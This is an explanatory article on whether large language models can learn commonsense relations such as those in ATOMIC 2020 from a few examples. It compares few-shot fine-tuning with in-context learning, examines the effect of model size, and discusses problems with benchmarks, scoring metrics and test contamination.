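# Learning commonsense relations from a few examples with large language models

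## What is a commonsense relation, and what is claimed about learning one?

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday life that nearly every adult takes for granted, such as that lemons are sour, that nails tend to be in walls, and that a student who missed class will want the notes. Attempts to give computers this kind of knowledge go back to 1959, when John McCarthy described a program called Advice Taker. The task has remained difficult, partly because people rarely write down facts their readers already know. A program that only collects explicit statements from text will therefore miss many of them.

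Since about 2019, researchers have also tried using large language models, which are trained on a large amount of text before they are given a particular task. The claim is that such a model can learn a new kind of commonsense fact from a handful of examples.

### Triples and graphs

Researchers usually record commonsense facts as triples of head, relation and tail. In (nail, AtLocation, wall), the head is "nail", the relation is AtLocation and the tail is "wall". The same relation also links a wrench to a garage and a gambler to a casino. Heads and tails are free phrases, unlike the entries of an encyclopedic database, and most heads have several good tails. Bread, for example, may be in a basket or in a pantry. The facts are also only generally true, since many nails are in boxes.

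A commonsense knowledge graph is a large collection of triples that uses a fixed list of relations. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes ConceptNet, a graph built from expert-made resources, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect knowledge. Many of its everyday facts come from Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT project with more than 15,000 contributors. A later version has 3.4 million English triples under 36 relations, but about 90% of the triples concern word meanings and categories, such as "a mango is a fruit". *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) presents a graph about events instead, with 877,000 descriptions under nine if-then relations, for example that if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment.

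Most experiments in this field use ATOMIC 2020, a successor to ATOMIC. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built it in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* from ATOMIC, 172,000 selected ConceptNet triples and a large amount of new crowdsourced material. It has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations: nine about social interaction, seven about physical things and seven about how events connect. Some relations have far more triples than others.

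| Relation | Example head | Example tail | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectUse | bread | make french toast | 165,590 |
| xWant (what X wants next) | X runs out of steam | to get some energy | 135,360 |
| HinderedBy | X adopts a cat | X is allergic to cats | 106,658 |
| AtLocation | bread | pantry | 20,221 |
| MadeUpOf | bread | dough | 3,345 |
| Causes | accident | injury | 376 |

People have to write the triples in such a graph. For HinderedBy alone, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers supply over 100,000 reasons why an event might not happen, and they paid about $15 an hour for their crowdsourcing. The designers also chose every relation in advance. If an application needs a kind of link that they left out, the graph can't supply it, however many triples it holds.

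### From language model to knowledge model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict the next word of a text; others, such as Google's BERT, predict a word hidden in a sentence. Training on a huge general collection of text is called pretraining, and it sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

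Researchers can get commonsense facts out of a pretrained language model in several ways. In zero-shot use, they give the model a question or an unfinished sentence with no examples. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the input before the new case and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the task, which changes the parameters. Writers use "few-shot" for both in-context learning and fine-tuning on a small set, which causes some confusion about whether the parameters were changed.

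Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, applied fine-tuning to triples. They took the first GPT, a network of 12 layers, and fed it the words of the head, then the relation, then the tail. Training minimized the quantity

L = −Σ log P(tail word *t* | head, relation, earlier tail words),

where the sum runs over the words of the tail only. The model therefore gets no credit for predicting the head or the relation, and each step of training makes the recorded tail a little more probable given the other two parts. The outcome is a knowledge model: give it a head and a relation, including a head that appears nowhere in the graph, and it writes a tail.

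To complete (nail, AtLocation, ?), the researcher first has to turn it into input for the model. COMET's original design for ATOMIC used a relation embedding, a new symbol that starts out as random numbers and gets its meaning entirely from the training examples. *Understanding Few-Shot Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), the central study of the few-shot claim, instead used a relation template, an ordinary phrase with slots, so that the input reads "You are likely to find a nail in a". The model then computes a probability for each word in its vocabulary to come next. In the simplest procedure, the program appends the most probable word, feeds the longer text back in and repeats until the model produces an end marker. In the study's tests, Google's T5 model, after fine-tuning on five triples per relation, produced "construction site", and GPT-3, with five examples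 in its input, produced "wall", both of which count as acceptable.

### How researchers score an answer

A fair test has to rule out copying from the training data. Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, report an earlier finding that many triples in a ConceptNet test set were rewordings of training triples, which inflated the scores. ATOMIC 2020 is therefore split by head, with about 1.08 million triples for training and 152,000 for testing, and no head appears in both parts. If "nail" is a test head, the fine-tuning data includes AtLocation triples for other objects but no triple that starts with "nail", so any information the model has about nails comes from pretraining.

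Human ratings are more trustworthy. Hwang and colleagues had three crowdworkers read each triple in plain words and rate it as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, far-fetched or false, or meaningless. The accept rate is the share of triples that a majority places in either of the first two categories. The graph's own triples have an accept rate of 91.3%, so a model that scores in the low nineties would be about as good as the data.

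Raters cost money, and most experiments rely on automatic metrics that compare the generated tail with the tails in the graph:

- BLEU measures how many of the generated words, or short runs of words, also occur in a recorded tail; BLEU-1 counts single words and BLEU-2 brings in pairs.
- METEOR matches word by word, allows for word stems and synonyms, and also counts how much of the recorded tail the answer covers.
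- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both tails contain in the same order.
- CIDEr measures shared runs of words and gives more weight to the rarer ones.

All four have a weakness with commonsense. If "wall" were the only recorded place for a nail, "construction site" would score zero because the two share no words, even though people accept that answer.

### What full training achieved, and what it cost

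By these standards COMET worked well. When it gave its most probable tail for each ATOMIC input, raters judged 77.5% of the tails correct, compared with 86.2% of those written by people. The figure for ConceptNet was 91.7%, but this is weaker evidence because the training and test sets share heads. For example, one of the "new" ConceptNet triples was that a doctor can save life, but the training set already included a triple about a doctor saving a person's life.

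Pretraining contributed to the result, as the same network without it dropped to 83.5% on ConceptNet. Bosselut and colleagues report that the only training triple about mangoes had them used for salsa. The pretrained model still completed "mango IsA" with "fruit", while the network without pretraining produced "spice", a plausible answer for something used in salsa.

When they trained the model on a tenth of the ATOMIC training triples, BLEU-2 was 12.7, not far below the 14.3 from the full set and about the same as a network trained on all the triples without pretraining. With a hundredth, it fell to 5.1. A hundredth of ATOMIC is still some 7,100 triples, or nearly 800 for each relation, so on this evidence the small GPT of 2018 was far from able to learn a relation from a handful of examples. It needed the expensive graph, and it could generate answers only for the relations that the graph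 contained.

### Asking without examples

Zero-shot use would remove the expense, and several groups tested it in 2019 and 2020. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, using fill-in-the-blank sentences, 11,458 of them from ConceptNet. They hid the tail and checked whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT-large, the best model they tried, did so for 19.2% of the ConceptNet sentences. Always guessing the most common tail for the relation would have scored 4.8%.

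The test behind the 19.2% score is harsh, because it accepts only single-word tails and counts only one answer as correct at a time. For "a pond is for", BERT's top prediction was "swimming", but the recorded answer was "fish". For "time is", BERT predicted "short", but the recorded answer was "finite". Petroni and colleagues also argue that their scores are a lower bound, because rewording a question sometimes produces the right answer.

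But other results suggest that even the correct answers depended partly on word association. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". When they negated ConceptNet sentences, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same in about 31% of cases, and its ranking of the whole vocabulary barely changed. When they put a plausible wrong word in front of 146 ConceptNet sentences that it had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can", it got 83% of them wrong. A review of this line of work, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), adds that BERT can guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording or from flaws in the benchmarks.

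Multiple-choice tests had similar results. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models without fine-tuning choose between sensible and senseless sentences on seven benchmarks. The best model averaged 67.0% correct, compared with 94.5% for people and 41.6% for random choice. When the researchers altered a sentence so that the right answer changed, the models tended to keep their original answer.

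Feldman and colleagues got more out of the same kind of model by working on the sentence and the score. They wrote several templates per relation, fixed the grammar and let a second language model pick the most natural version. They then scored the triple by pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log P(tail | head, relation) − log P(tail | relation),

which measures how much the head raises the probability of the tail. The subtraction keeps a common word like "house" from scoring well with every head. (In practice they gave the first term an adjustable weight.) On the task of telling real ConceptNet triples from scrambled ones, this reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 78.8. A network trained on 100,000 triples reached 89.2. On candidate triples from Wikipedia the order reversed: two raters gave the zero-shot method's top choices an average of 3.00 out of 4, and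 no trained network got above 2.61. Training on a graph had apparently fitted those networks to that graph.

Judging a finished triple is easier than writing a tail, though, and the zero-shot models did poorly at writing. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, each relation as an English prompt. Raters accepted 36.6% of its tails on ATOMIC 2020, compared with 72.5% after fine-tuning on the whole graph. HinderedBy was the extreme case. Raters accepted 1.3% of 378 zero-shot answers for that relation, compared with 85% for a fully trained knowledge model built on BART, a smaller network.

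Some of this failure comes from the prompting method. T5 learns in pretraining to fill short gaps, so Da and colleagues had to make it fill up to seven in a row to get a phrase, which they call a workaround. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) found that the prompt format and scoring function can change the conclusion about a model's common sense. A low zero-shot score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, though it is good evidence that the method used can't reliably extract it.

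### The claim in four parts

Using a whole graph was more reliable than using no examples, but it took far more resources. Da and colleagues tried a middle option, using a few triples per relation. The number of triples per relation is called the example budget, or *n*. Their study exists in two versions with different experiments and figures. In the earlier version, a model with *n* = 5 came within six percentage points of the accept rate of a model trained on all of ATOMIC 2020. The larger claim that grew out of this work combines four statements, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

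1. **The knowledge is mostly there after pretraining.** The division by head gives some support, since a model that answers well about unseen heads must have got its information about them somewhere else. Hwang and colleagues had already suggested that fine-tuning on a graph may teach a model an interface to what it has, more than new facts.
2. **A few examples are enough to bring it out.** This does not follow from the presence of the knowledge. A model might hold the facts and still need thousands of triples before it wrote them down on request, and COMET's collapse on a hundredth of ATOMIC is what that would look like.
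3. **Larger models need fewer examples.** The first GPT had about 110 million parameters and the largest T5 has 11 billion. If size is what made the difference, scores at a small *n* should rise with it when the training data and the procedure stay the same.
4. **Annotators should spend their time on new relations, and not on more triples for old ones.** This is advice about money, and it needs more than the other three. The few-shot model has to be good enough for the purpose, and the next thousand triples for an old relation have to buy less than the first few for a new one.

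## How well does a model do with three examples of each relation?

Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the largest T5 model on three triples for each of the 23 relations in ATOMIC 2020, a total of 69 of the graph's 1.33 million triples. Their paper, *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, the published version of the central study, reports that raters accepted 75.7% of the tails the model then wrote for new heads, compared with 86.4% after training on the graph's full training set. So 69 triples were enough for a usable knowledge model, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

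### How the experiment worked

The researchers picked the examples for each relation by drawing heads at random and taking one tail for each, so the three examples of AtLocation would be about three different things. They put each triple into its relation's template, which turned an xWant triple into a sentence such as "After PersonX misses class, PersonX would want the notes". They then fine-tuned the model on the 69 sentences for three epochs (passes through the data).

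The model receives very little training. In the earlier version of the study, with five triples per relation, Da and colleagues trained it on 115 triples for three epochs. Each update of the parameters used four triples, making about 87 updates in total. They saved the model after each epoch and kept the copy that best fitted the training triples. They did not use ATOMIC 2020's separate development set to choose the copy, because that would have added far more labelled triples than a few-shot experiment allows.

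With only three examples of each relation, one odd triple makes up a third of the model's training data for that relation, so the results depend partly on which examples are chosen. The researchers therefore repeated the training with five random sets of examples and averaged the automatic metrics.

One experiment compared T5 with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as T5. GPT-3 learned in context, from three examples of the relation it had to complete.

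### The accept rates

| Model and method | Earlier version (*n* = 5) | Published version (*n* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zero-shot | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | – | 39.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on *n* examples | – | 40.1% |
| GPT-3, *n* examples in the input | 73.0% | 71.7% |
| T5, fine-tuned on *n* examples | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| T5, fine-tuned on the full training set | 84.6% | 86.4% |

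GPT-3 shows the effect of three examples most clearly, because only the input changes. Adding them raised its accept rate from 39.9% to 71.7%. For T5, the earlier version of the paper reports a zero-shot BLEU-1 of 6.7, using the gap-filling workaround, and the published version reports 24.2 after fine-tuning on three examples per relation.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on three examples raised its score only from 36.6% to 40.1%, and in the earlier version, putting five examples in its input raised it to 38.3%. The same model reached 72.5% after training on the whole graph, so it could learn the task from enough data. A handful of examples is clearly not enough for some language models. Size is the most obvious possible explanation, since T5 is about seven times as large as GPT-2 XL.

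Surprisingly, T5 with three or five examples per relation did better than GPT-2 XL trained on more than a million triples, so a large model can make up for missing data. But in 2021 BART, with only about 0.4 billion parameters, was still ahead of every few-shot model, reaching 84.5% after full training.

### Six points or eleven?

The "within 6%" in the earlier version's abstract is the difference between 84.6 and 78.6. In the published version, the gap is 10.7 points. Anyone who quotes the 6% should add that it comes from five examples per relation and one particular pair of ratings.

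The gap widened partly because the few-shot score fell by 2.9 points, as one would expect with three examples instead of five. It also widened because the score for full training rose by 1.8 points, which can't be due to the change in the number of few-shot examples, since full training uses all the triples in both versions. Accept rates can apparently differ by a point or two between separate rounds of training and rating for other reasons, so the 2.9-point drop is not a precise measure of the effect of using two fewer examples.

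The gap looks larger when measured by error rates. Raters rejected 24.3% of the few-shot model's tails and 13.6% of the fully trained model's. Someone who adds the output to a knowledge graph without checking it would therefore get nearly twice the share of bad tails from the few-shot model.

The published version also has a mistake in an appendix table. A row labeled *n* = 3 repeats the figures that the main text reports for *n* = 30, so a reader could wrongly conclude that three examples work as well as thirty. The figures used here for three examples come from the main results.

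### Why the automatic scores look much worse

The few-shot T5 scores about half as high as the fully trained T5 on BLEU-1 (24.2 against 48.2), but its accept rate is nearly nine tenths as high. These measures differ too much for both to be a good description of how much worse the few-shot model is.

Most of the difference probably comes from phrasing. A model that trains on a million tails learns not only what the right answers are like but also how ATOMIC's crowdworkers word them and which answers they give most often. Three examples can't convey much of that. Given the head "PersonX wants to learn how to sing" and the relation xWant, T5 with five examples per relation wrote "to take voice lessons". Suppose the graph's only tail for this head and relation were "to find a teacher". Only one of the four generated words, "to", matches, so BLEU-1 would be 25. The senseless answer "to eat a sandwich"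 would get 50, because it shares "to" and "a".

The study marks as acceptable several other tails that a crowdworker would be unlikely to have worded the same way. The model gave "statewide transportation" as a use of a state highway and "PersonX doesn't have money to pay the vet" as something that could stop a person from taking a pet to the vet.

In the earlier version, the overlap scores put two models in the wrong order. GPT-2 XL, after full training, had a ROUGE-L of 48.5 and a CIDEr of 65.3, while T5 with five examples had 25.7 and 19.2, but raters accepted more of T5's tails (78.6% against 72.5%). *CANDLE* (2024), a study of generating commonsense triples with language models, found the same thing with newer models on ATOMIC 2020. ChatGPT without examples had a BLEU-1 of 11.8 and GPT-2 XL trained on the graph had 42.2, but expert raters found about equally many of their tails plausible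 (78.5% and 76.5%). *CANDLE* gives length as one reason, because GPT-2 trained on the graph writes short tails like the recorded ones, while Meta's Llama 2 tends to write longer and more detailed ones, which raters like.

Overlap scores are still useful for comparing two runs of the same model after similar training, because the style of the tails is much the same. They are a poor way to compare training on three examples of each relation with training on a million examples. Human ratings have problems too, but they are a better guide for this comparison, and they are around ten points lower when the model is trained on only 69 triples.

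### Did fine-tuning beat in-context learning?

T5 outscored GPT-3 by 4.0 points in the published version and 5.6 in the earlier one, with a sixteenth of the parameters. Da and colleagues concluded in the earlier version that fine-tuning may be a richer way to adapt a model than putting examples in its input. They also pointed out that only a limited number of examples fit in the input, while fine-tuning can use any number.

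The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the two models did not learn from the same examples. T5 trained on triples from all 23 relations, 69 in the published version and 115 in the earlier one. GPT-3 was given only the three or five for the relation being tested. Calling both "*n* = 3" is correct per relation, but T5 had 23 times as many examples in total.

The extra triples could well have helped. Many ATOMIC relations resemble each other. For example, xWant and oWant both describe what someone would want after an event, and their tails have the same form. Examples of one relation also show what all the relations have in common, such as that the answer should be a short phrase. The study provides some evidence of this, as prior training on other relations helped T5 with a relation it had very few examples of. But that training used most of the graph, so it is hard to say what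 66 additional triples would do.

The sample answers in the earlier version suggest where GPT-3 was losing points. Of 15 pairs of tails, the table marks all 15 from T5 as acceptable and 8 from GPT-3. The selection overstates T5's performance, since its accept rate over the whole test was 78.6%. Several of GPT-3's failures repeat the head. After "PersonX wants to learn how to sing", it answered that the person would want "to learn how to sing". Asked how people would see someone who wants to learn how to swim, it wrote "to be able to swim", which is a wish rather than a description. Such answers suggest that GPT-3 failed to pick up what kind of tail the relation requires, more than that it lacked facts about singing or swimming, and further examples might have corrected them.

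T5 and GPT-3 also differed in design and pretraining. In the earlier version, GPT-3's accept rate and overlap scores are identical to those Hwang and colleagues had already published, so the comparison combines results from two studies. A fairer test would have put all 69 triples into GPT-3's input, where they would probably have fitted, or fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 on each relation's three triples, though the best test would use one model for both methods.

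### The same comparison on newer models

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used the same models for fine-tuning and in-context learning. They noted that earlier comparisons had involved models of different sizes, as T5 and GPT-3 are. With equal numbers of examples, and models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the two methods generalized about equally well to test sets that differed from the training data, though the results of both varied a lot.

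Studies still disagree on whether fine-tuning or in-context learning works better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how the experiments were set up. Among studies that favored fine-tuning, they found unequal model sizes, unequal numbers of examples and high variance between runs. Some studies that favored in-context learning had fine-tuned for only one to five epochs. The T5 experiment has both kinds of problem. T5 had an advantage because it was given more examples than GPT-3, but it was trained for three epochs, which may have been too few for it to perform at its best.

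Ghosh and colleagues then taught artificial languages to 18 open models, giving both methods the same strings. Fine-tuning was better at telling correct new strings from corrupted ones, but the two methods did equally well when the test strings came from a different language. The languages were designed so that pretraining would not help with their content, which keeps prior knowledge from confounding the comparison. Commonsense relations depend on that knowledge, so the result may not apply to them.

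*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) is a closer match. It is mainly about a different technique, in which one model edits the parameters of another, but it also tests the ordinary methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The six tasks were antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English-to-French translation, doubling a number and adding seven to it. The two fine-tuning methods were LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, and a rank-one update, which changes a single weight matrix in a very restricted way. Each task had its own fine-tuning run, so neither method could learn from examples of another relation. The table gives the average percentage correct.

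| Method | 4 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 77.7 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| Fine-tuning, all parameters | 68.1 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 70.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuning, rank-one update | 77.3 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

With four examples, in-context learning scored nearly ten points higher than full fine-tuning, the method Da and colleagues had used, which adjusts every parameter. The most restricted form of fine-tuning matched in-context learning. By 32 examples, the differences had almost disappeared. The fine-tuning runs also had an advantage not shown in the column headings, because Skianis and Likas used 30 more labelled pairs to choose their learning rates and stopping points. At the example counts used in the T5 experiment, these results therefore give no sign that fine-tuning is the stronger method, and full fine-tuning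 looks weaker. These relations are simpler than xWant or HinderedBy, though, and nearly every question has one right answer.

Fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning as the number of examples grows. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, the 9-billion-parameter model got 57.1% right by in-context learning and 52.8% by full fine-tuning. With about 150, fine-tuning reached 69.7%, while in-context learning had not improved (56.6%). The other two model sizes showed the same pattern. The order at 30 examples depends on the fine-tuning method, however, since fine-tuning with LoRA scored 59.1%. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that, on different tasks, three examples in the input matched fine-tuning on 5,000, and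 fine-tuning did better only with more data than that.

Bornschein and colleagues also combined fine-tuning with in-context learning, which Da and colleagues had not considered. They fine-tuned the model on inputs that contained solved examples, and supplied examples again when they tested it. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% with 30 examples and 78.7% with about 150, well above either method alone. With only about three examples, the combination usually did no better than in-context learning. Someone with a few dozen triples for a new relation would therefore probably do better to use both methods.

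Fine-tuned models can also do worse when the wording changes, which an accept rate on fixed templates would not show. Skianis and Likas fine-tuned models on sixteen pairs in one wording, then tested them in another, a question-and-answer format. The fine-tuned models fell to between 48% and 62%, depending on the method. In-context learning stayed at 89%, although it had the benefit of examples in the new wording. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise found that models can generalize better from information in their input than from fine-tuning on it. It proposes having the model first draw inferences from the data in context, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning does save computation on every later question, because a tuned model needs no examples in its input.

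On ATOMIC 2020 itself, *CANDLE* compared giving a model examples in its input with training it on the whole graph. Raters found 48.5% of the tails from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 plausible without examples, 65.5% with five examples and 74.0% after training. The 8.5-point gap between five examples and training is close to the 10.7-point gap for T5, but each rate is based on only 200 tails, with a margin of error of six or seven points. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, reached 78.5% without examples and 81.0% with five, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

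## Do larger models need fewer examples?

Three examples per relation made T5 a usable knowledge model but barely helped GPT-2 XL, which has about a seventh as many parameters. Those two networks differ in more than size, so Da and colleagues also compared three versions of T5 itself. They trained each version on 3, 30 or 300 triples per relation and kept the training settings the same. These are the BLEU-1 scores for the smallest and largest budgets:

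| Model | Parameters | *n* = 3 | *n* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 23.5 | 39.1 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 24.2 | 39.1 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 10.8 points with three examples, but by only 2.1 points with 300. Size therefore helps more when examples are scarce, as expected if larger models need fewer examples.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first increase in size, though. Going from 60 million to 770 million parameters, a 13-fold increase, adds 10.1 points at *n* = 3. A further 14-fold increase, to 11 billion, adds 0.7, less than the standard deviation of 1.7 between the largest model's runs. On BLEU-1, it isn't clear that larger models do better above 770 million parameters, although the earlier version of the paper concluded that they do better at every budget.

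This also makes size a less convincing explanation for GPT-2 XL's failure. T5-Large has half as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but judged by overlap scores, it learned from three examples about as well as T5-11B did. T5's design or pretraining may have mattered more. Human ratings of T5-Large would be a better test.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how far extra examples can make up for a smaller model. T5-11B is about 180 times larger than T5-Small, but T5-Small with 30 examples per relation beats T5-11B with three on BLEU-1 and METEOR, though not on ROUGE-L or CIDEr. Using 30 examples instead of three means writing 621 more triples across all 23 relations.

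Neither the effect of model size nor the effect of extra examples is measured very precisely. With three examples, T5-11B has a mean CIDEr of 18.1, but the standard deviation between runs is 7.9. Extra examples may also raise the overlap scores just by bringing the model's wording closer to ATOMIC's. Using the same settings for every size may have lowered T5-Small's scores. Three epochs on 69 triples allow only a few dozen updates, and a small network may need more updates or a different learning rate.

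### Size and in-context learning

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, by Xiang Lorraine Li and colleagues, covers a much wider range of sizes. They tested six models from DeepMind's Gopher family, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All six learned from the same text, so they differ mainly in size.

The researchers used four multiple-choice benchmarks:

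- HellaSwag describes a short scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog, and offers four continuations.
- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things fits in a sentence. After "The GPS and map helped me navigate home", the model has to decide which of the two got turned off when the speaker got lost.
- Social IQa asks about people's motives, feelings and next steps, with three options. Its writers based the situations on ATOMIC, so it is the closest of the four to the triples that Da and colleagues used.
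- PIQA gives a practical goal, such as making Halloween lanterns, and two ways to achieve it.

The program computed the average log-probability of each option's words given the question and chose the option with the highest average. In the few-shot tests, the researchers put 1, 10 or 64 solved questions before the new one. They repeated these tests with five to ten random sets of examples, and the results varied very little. The table gives the percentage correct for the smallest and largest models. In the "answer only" column, the model received the options without the question.

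| Benchmark | Chance | Model | Answer only | No examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 44M | 25.8 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| | | 280B | 57.0 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 44M | 48.5 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| | | 280B | 50.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| Social IQa | 33 | 44M | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.9 |
| | | 280B | 36.3 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | 44M | 60.2 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| | | 280B | 73.2 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

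The results on Social IQa fit the claim well. The three models with fewer than half a billion parameters gained nothing from 64 examples, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points, the 7.1-billion model 6.1 and the 280-billion model 7.3. With 64 examples, the 1.4-billion model scored 50.5%, about the same as the 280-billion model, which is 200 times larger, scored without examples. A single example did not help any of the six models.

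On HellaSwag, the examples hardly helped at any size, and on PIQA the largest model gained one point. On WinoGrande, the 280-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points, but the 7.1-billion one lost 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that Social IQa is different because its text is less natural, so examples help show the model what the task requires. A HellaSwag question is already ordinary text to continue. If they are right, a large model's advantage in learning from examples appears mainly when the task is unclear without them, as it often is with a new relation.

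### Choosing an answer without the question

The answer-only control tests whether a model needs the question to pick the right answer. In one Social IQa item, Tracy took Jesse's students on a field trip and paid for everyone, and the question is what Tracy is like. In the control, the model scores only the options, such as "selfish" and "very generous". If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should do no better than chance.

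The answer-only score stays close to chance on WinoGrande and Social IQa, even for the largest model. But between the smallest and largest models, it rises from 25.8% to 57.0% on HellaSwag and from 60.2% to 73.2% on PIQA. A rising benchmark score therefore does not by itself show that larger models are better at working out what follows from a situation, because some of the rise comes from recognizing which option looks like a correct answer.

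Subtracting the answer-only score from the full score gives a better idea of how much the question contributes. By this measure, larger models make more use of the question on all four tests. From the smallest model to the largest, the question's contribution rises from 2.2 points to 22.1 on HellaSwag, from 2.8 to 20.3 on WinoGrande, from 6.5 to 13.9 on Social IQa and from 2.4 to 7.3 on PIQA. The rise on PIQA is only 4.9 points, while the full score rises by 17.9.

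The subtraction may remove too much. A model that rejects a physically absurd set of instructions without knowing their purpose could be using common sense. But many of HellaSwag's wrong options, which the first GPT wrote, have cruder faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a newer model to check all 10,042 questions in the validation set. It flagged implausible wrong options in 85.1% of the questions, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats.

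Newer models show the same pattern. According to Chizhov and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gets about 66% of HellaSwag right with the question and 48% without it. The 32-billion-parameter version gets 84% with the question and 62% without it, so most of the improvement with size also appears when the question is removed. Across all their tests, removing the question left about 68% of the models' answers unchanged, including many wrong ones.

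Larger models are also better at things other than common sense, which makes their benchmark scores harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on the same four benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. Models with higher benchmark scores also tended to score higher on some of these tasks, mainly those about false beliefs and physical plausibility. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and results on general tests, but a study of only 23 models could easily have missed a real relationship. In a separate analysis, the commonsense scores helped predict how models from an unfamiliar family would do on a few of the tasks.

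### A forecast from 2021

Li and colleagues also estimated how large a model given no examples would have to be to match people. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the six models' scores against the logarithm of parameter count and extended it to the human score.

| Benchmark | Human score | Forecast size in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95% | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 95% | 102 trillion |
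| WinoGrande | 94% | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 84% | over 10^18 |

The forecast for Social IQa is so extreme because the score rose by only about two points for each tenfold increase in model size. The researchers concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to reach human performance in the near future. They suggested training directly on commonsense data, or learning from images and physical experience as well as text.

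The forecast holds only if nothing but model size changes. In 2021, for example, UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six commonsense datasets, already beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by more than ten points on all four benchmarks.

Later models have also done better than their size would predict. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 84% on HellaSwag, which the Gopher line reaches at about 250 billion. When the model was shown all four options and asked to name the best one, it scored 92%, which the line reaches at about 900 billion. On PIQA, Chizhov and colleagues report 86.4% for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, a score the line reaches at about 1.5 trillion.

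Progress among small models looks more modest in *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report that compares recent open models, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Without further training for the tests, they score about 76% to 82% on PIQA and 61% to 71% on WinoGrande. The best match the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which scored 80.5% and 71.1%. But the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher already scored 77.4% and 64.6%, so the recent models have gained only a few points over a 2021 model of similar size.

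Some of the gains come from how researchers run the test. Changing the scoring method and the format raised the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher's HellaSwag score from 50.8% to 70.5%, twice the gain from increasing the model's size to 280 billion parameters. Letting the model compare the options raised the score of a 32-billion Qwen model by eight points but did not help OLMo 2, which is the same size. Test conditions probably also explain why Gemma 3 scored only 58.9% on WinoGrande when Chizhov and colleagues tested it, about the same as the 1.4-billion Gopher.

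Test questions that appear in the training text are another likely cause. Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) counts a question as contaminated if enough of it consists of sequences of eight word pieces that also occur in the training text. It estimates how much contamination raises the score by comparing the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the uncontaminated questions.

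| Benchmark | Contaminated questions | Estimated gain, 8B model | Estimated gain, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.2 |

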